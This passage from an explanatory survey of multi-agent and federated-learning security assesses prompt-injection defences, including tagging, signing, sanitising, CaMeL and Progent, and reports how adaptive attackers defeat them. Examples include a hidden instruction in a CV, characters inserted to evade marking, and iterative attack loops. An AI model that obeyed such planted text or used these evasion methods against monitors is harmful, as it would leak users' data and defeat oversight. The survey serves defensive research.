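| Form | Secret data leakage | Free-riding | System disruption | False information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-silo training | Measured | Measured | Measured | Measured for a dishonest aggregator |
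| Cross-device training | Argued only | Not applicable, unless devices earn rewards | Measured on small models | Measured for backdoors, on small models |
| Training without a central server | Argued only | Measured for missing updates | Measured | Argued only |
| Retrieval over several owners' documents | Argued only; measured with one owner | Argued only | Argued only | Argued only; measured with one owner |
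| Agents of different organisations | Argued only; measured with one owner | Measured for hijacked agents | Argued only; measured with one owner | Argued only; measured with one owner |

Free-riding hardly applies to most phones because an app's maker usually gives everyone the finished model, and phone owners never promised to contribute. The two forms in which members exchange text are the most open to prompt injection, but most of the evidence on them comes from systems with a single owner.

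### When the members are sovereign states

The alliance that Lee and colleagues describe is a cross-silo federation, a type that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider fairly safe. In their tests, mislabelled data from a few organisations did not lower the shared model's general accuracy, even with plain averaging. They argue that direct tampering with updates is also unlikely, because banks and hospitals are bound by contract and have professionals to maintain their software.

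This is less reassuring for an alliance. The tests covered only attempts to make a model worse in general, while an enemy may prefer to create one particular blind spot. The model's general scores might then stay the same, as they did in the attack on a model's refusals. A treaty could replace a contract, but a state is unlikely to let its allies inspect the classified computers and data it uses for training. An ally might also cheat on purpose, or not know that an enemy has broken into its network.

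Several of the defences assume a party that all participants trust, but in an alliance one of the allies would probably have to run the aggregator or choose who does. The group tests in *FedGT* need sample data similar to the participants' own, which could mean handing the aggregator real intelligence. If the allies hide their updates from the aggregator, they lose most ways of finding a poisoner, but if they share them, the country running it may be able to reconstruct some of their data. Expelling a suspect is a diplomatic decision as well as a technical one, and the expelled ally keeps its copy of the model.

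Proofs could replace part of an audit. With a system like that of Lesaignoux and colleagues, every ally could check that the host had averaged the updates correctly without seeing the other allies' updates. Lee and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs as future work. But a proof that the calculation was correct doesn't show that the data behind it were genuine.

It is unclear whether any alliance has such a model. The abstract of Lee and colleagues' paper describes federated learning as "increasingly being adopted in military collaborations", but the body reports only that armed forces are considering it and that the US Department of Defense is exploring it with allies and others. In *Decentralized Defense*, an opinion article published by the defence association AFCEA, Filmore explains what the method could do for the US military and calls for investment in pilots. Her example of existing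 use is a diagnostic model that competing private hospitals trained together.

Neither source names a military model in service. Armed forces might keep one secret, so this is only weak evidence that none exists. The evidence that consumer products use federated learning is much firmer. According to Avent and colleagues, by 2019 Google was using it extensively in Gboard, and Apple was using it for its own keyboard and for recognising the phrase "Hey Siri".

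## Defences on the messages between agents

Attacks that spread through a group of agents travel as text, so developers can try to stop them in the messages without knowing what the attacker wants. They can label, sign or filter messages, or restrict what an agent may do after reading one. Several of these methods worked well against a fixed set of attacks but badly against attackers who adapted to them.

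### Labelling messages by sender

Lee and Tiwari proposed a defence called LLM Tagging alongside their Prompt Infection attack in 2024. A program puts the sending agent's name in front of each message, so the next agent can tell that the text came from another agent and not from the user. On its own, tagging cut the attack's success rate by only 5%. Later research on role confusion suggests that a model may obey a text even when it has correct information about where the text came from.

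Tagging worked better with older defences. The attack success rate fell to 16% when a program also repeated the user's request around other agents' replies, and to 3% when the prompt also told agents never to change the user's instructions. Tagging worked best with marking, which adds a special symbol to agents' text to distinguish it from the user's. Together, they stopped every attack that Lee and Tiwari tried.

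Marking alone also looked perfect at first, with an attacker success rate of 0%. Lee and Tiwari then inserted extra characters into the planted text so that the symbol no longer set it apart, and the success rate rose to 76%. They describe no similar attempt to adapt the attack to the combination of tagging and marking, so its perfect score may be no more reliable than marking's first one. They also wrote all their attacks by hand, and warn that computer-generated attacks can get past defences of this kind.

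### Signing, filtering and monitoring

Paul and Nandy tested four defences on their six-agent financial system:

1. Message signing adds a cryptographic signature to each message, with a record of the agent that wrote it, the task it belongs to and the agents that contributed earlier. Receiving agents set unsigned messages aside.
2. Sanitising checks each message for an unexpected format, excessive length and anything that a small classifier identifies as an instruction.
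3. Scoped tool access gives each agent only the tools its role requires. A gateway outside the model enforces the limits.
4. Anomaly detection compares the traffic with a map of which agents should write to each other, and flags unexpected recipients, volumes, content or sequences.

The table shows the attack success rate for each of their four categories of attack.

| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
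|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in system prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Scoped tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing alone cut attacks through internal messages by 91%, from 31% to 2.8%, which is the most surprising figure. Paul and Nandy attribute this to the inability of injected instructions to forge a valid signature. Signing would stop an outsider who slips a message into the channel, but the most successful attack in this category starts with a compromised agent, whose software signs whatever the agent writes. In the recruiter's office, the database agent would put a valid signature on a shortlist that contained the hidden sentence from the CV. As with signed agent cards, the signature would not show whether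 the text is true or, as Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) point out in *MESA*, whether the sender is compromised.

The arithmetic is also a problem. The category contains four attacks, and Paul and Nandy credit signing with preventing three of them. The fourth, in which an agent writes answers so long that they crowd out the system prompt, succeeded 28% of the time without the defence. If signing stopped the other three completely and did not affect the fourth, the average would be

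(0 + 0 + 0 + 28) ÷ 4 = 7%

The explanation therefore does not account for a result as good as the reported 2.8%, even if signing works perfectly. The researchers may have inserted the test messages into the channel without a valid key, in which case the experiment did not test a compromised agent. Or the receiving agents may have used the record of contributors to reject messages that drew on outside documents. Paul and Nandy describe no such rule, and it would also reject many honest messages, since every shortlist draws on CVs.

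Signing would still expose an agent that writes messages in other agents' names, as the compromised agents in MAD-SPEAR did. If an organisation found a planted instruction, the record of contributors would also help trace which agents had handled it. This matters most when agents belong to different organisations and no central program has access to all the messages. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) notes that certifying agents and enforcing communication rules does not address misbehaviour by authorised agents. It calls for a verifiable record of actions and delegations that auditors can check afterwards.

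The overall result contains a smaller discrepancy. Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting each category by its number of attacks reproduces the first figure:

(3 × 19 + 4 × 43 + 4 × 31 + 3 × 28) ÷ 14 = 31.2%

The same calculation for the last row of the table gives

(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) ÷ 14 = 3.2%

If the table is right, the defences did slightly better than the stated total. A more serious weakness is that the researchers refined their planted texts against the rules in the system prompts, then reused them unchanged against the new defences. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might succeed more often.

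The delay was small, about 225 milliseconds for a workflow that normally took 4.8 seconds. False alarms could be more of a nuisance. The sanitiser's classifier had a false positive rate of 2.3%, and the example workflow has 15 internal messages. If that rate applies to each message independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.977¹⁵ ≈ 29%

Monitoring only the most important channels would reduce this overhead. Li, Domico and colleagues rank channels by their position in the network and by how much the system's accuracy drops without them. In a customer-service system, placing a detector on the top fifth of channels prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for random placement. However, accuracy on ordinary tasks was lower, at 93.3% compared with 97.4%.

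Scoped tool access has the firmest basis of the four defences, because even a fully compromised agent can't use a tool that the gateway withholds. But an attacker can still misuse the tools an agent is allowed to use, or make it ask a more privileged agent for help. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a program that addresses this by tracking information across agents. It gives each agent, tool and database a security label, records the path that leads to each action, and can block the action or ask the user. For example, a rule could stop a guest's message from leading to a command that unlocks the front door. No attack in the paper's tests succeeded, and agents completed about as many tasks as without protection. Here too, the main attack tests used existing benchmarks, so they don't show how well the rules would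 stop an attacker who looks for a path they allow.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes planted texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to write better ones. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although the papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported rates near zero.

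Spotlighting, from which Lee and Tiwari took marking, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. Of four detectors that screen text for injections, one let through 71% of adaptive attacks and the other three more than 90%. Paul and Nandy's sanitiser may also be vulnerable, since it relies partly on a similar classifier. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

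Unlike many real attackers, these had a great deal of computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see a score for how suspicious each attempt looked. An applicant who sends one CV gets no such feedback. But an attacker who can buy or copy the same software could practise on it first, so a defence should not depend on the attacker having few attempts.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, but attackers can use them too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 tries between them. Each attack aimed to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading when the user had asked to book a tutor. A model therefore couldn't pass the test just by recognising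 dangerous actions.

The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the target model resisted every try.

| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
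| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

A developer who tested Gemini 4 Argon with only the weaker attacker would have found almost nothing wrong with it. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios with the same number of tries, and in 34 with the full number of tries.

The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models, so these figures don't describe finished products. In a small test with those defences on, attackers with 25 tries succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. That test also used a different attacking model and different scenarios, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much the outside defences help.

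### Separating instructions from data

Some designs assume that a model will sometimes obey planted text and limit the consequences. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes one of the best known, CaMeL, which works in three steps:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a complete plan.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts the information that the plan needs. It has no tools.
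3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It records where each piece of information came from and checks a security policy before every use of a tool.

In the recruiter's office, the plan might be to search the records, check each CV for a forklift licence, and invite the applicants who have one. Suppose a CV contains a hidden instruction to email everyone's records to a stranger. Only the second model reads the CV, and it cannot add a step to the plan or send an email. If the instruction makes that model return the stranger's address instead of an applicant's, the policy can still stop private records from being sent there.

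*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the published results of such designs. On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and they used about 2.8 times as many tokens with CaMeL. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. However, CaMeL's designers showed that some information can leak indirectly, for example through an error that the attacker triggers on purpose.

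Defences reduce an agent's usefulness much more when it can't plan everything in advance, which is the case in only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan and follow a useful instruction it finds along the way, such as a request to log in before paying. The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

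| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 (detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Meta SecAlign (specially trained model) | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT (initial plan, with checks on changes) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
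| Progent (rules for each use of a tool) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks. The test may have put designs of this type at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers told agents not to ask users for confirmation, and CaMeL relies on the user's approval when untrusted text would lead to an action. Meta SecAlign seems to offer the best balance between security and task completion, but Nasr and colleagues beat it 96% of the time. *AgentDyn* used a well-known attack template that did not adapt to any defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than its results suggest.

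There is little evidence on adaptive attacks against these stricter designs. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The defence cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%. The researchers then disguised the planted instruction as a routine step to try to fool the language model that writes Progent's rules. The success rate fell further, to 2.6%, possibly because the disguise also made the agent less likely to act on the instruction. The researchers call this weak evidence because they tried only one handwritten attack. Their company builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

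A multi-agent system could apply CaMeL's principle by having the orchestrator plan from the user's request alone and treat every other agent's reply as data. This would block the false error messages that Triedman and colleagues used, but it would also prevent the orchestrator from finding another way to do the job after a real error.

### War games and joint policy drafting

For military federations, Lee and colleagues propose one technical and one political countermeasure, both combining language models with human experts. In the technical one, "red team" models simulate attacks and "blue team" models devise defences, while military experts review the tactics and results. The two sides keep adapting to each other until the defences reach an acceptable level. Other language models then monitor the deployed system, handle minor problems automatically and refer serious ones to experts.

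In the political countermeasure, experts first set out the alliance's basic security needs. Language models turn these into draft policies and look for risks and gaps in enforcement. Policy experts then review the drafts and send back unsuitable ones, such as those that are too broad. An AI oversight committee approves the policies and distributes them.

Lee and colleagues tested neither proposal. The war games have an advantage over fixed test sets because the attackers adapt. However, Kurakin and colleagues' results show how the war games could mislead. If the alliance's red team used a weaker model than the enemy's, the defences might reach an "acceptable level" and still fail. The monitoring models would also have to read the attackers' text, which could contain instructions for them.

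The allies could draft rules together to settle questions that filtering can't, such as how much data each ally must contribute and who may see the others' updates. Lee and colleagues describe a procedure for writing such rules but don't supply the rules. The allies would still have to agree on them, and the proposal doesn't explain what happens if they don't.

### Which attacks these defences can reach

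Defences on the channel work best against data leakage through agents, because stolen records have to leave in a message or through a tool, where a program can check them. They can't protect secrets that a jointly trained model has memorised. Those secrets need an earlier defence, such as masking.

Defences on the messages between agents can also prevent some free-riding. A check on who is making a request, such as ResGate, can keep a stranger from using someone else's agent. But it can't detect a federation member that withholds its data, because that member sends no suspicious text.

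Defences on messages between agents can only target disruption that spreads through those messages. Length limits and anomaly detection might stop a contagious loop like CORBA, but neither has been tested against an adaptive version of it. Limiting the money a single agent wastes on padded tool results requires a token budget instead, and poisoned model updates don't pass through the agents' channel.

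Even when a defence blocks a message, the attack may have another route or may already have had lasting effects. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, that cleaning up after an attack includes revoking any permissions that agents have passed on, as well as clearing planted text from memory. They also found that 42 of 44 evaluations used a fixed set of agents, so there is little evidence about open systems, where agents from different organisations come and go.

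False information is the hardest class of attack to stop in the messages between agents. Filters and separate planning can block an instruction to lie, but Narisetty and colleagues note that controlling an agent's actions does not stop a document from producing a misleading summary. The applicant's false forklift licence could reach the recruiter in a correctly signed message with the expected format, length and recipient. When several agents do the same subtask, the orchestrator can choose the answer that agrees best with the others. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) finds that this works if malicious agents are a minority and the honest ones usually answer correctly. Comparing answers would not help if all the agents had read the same false CV.
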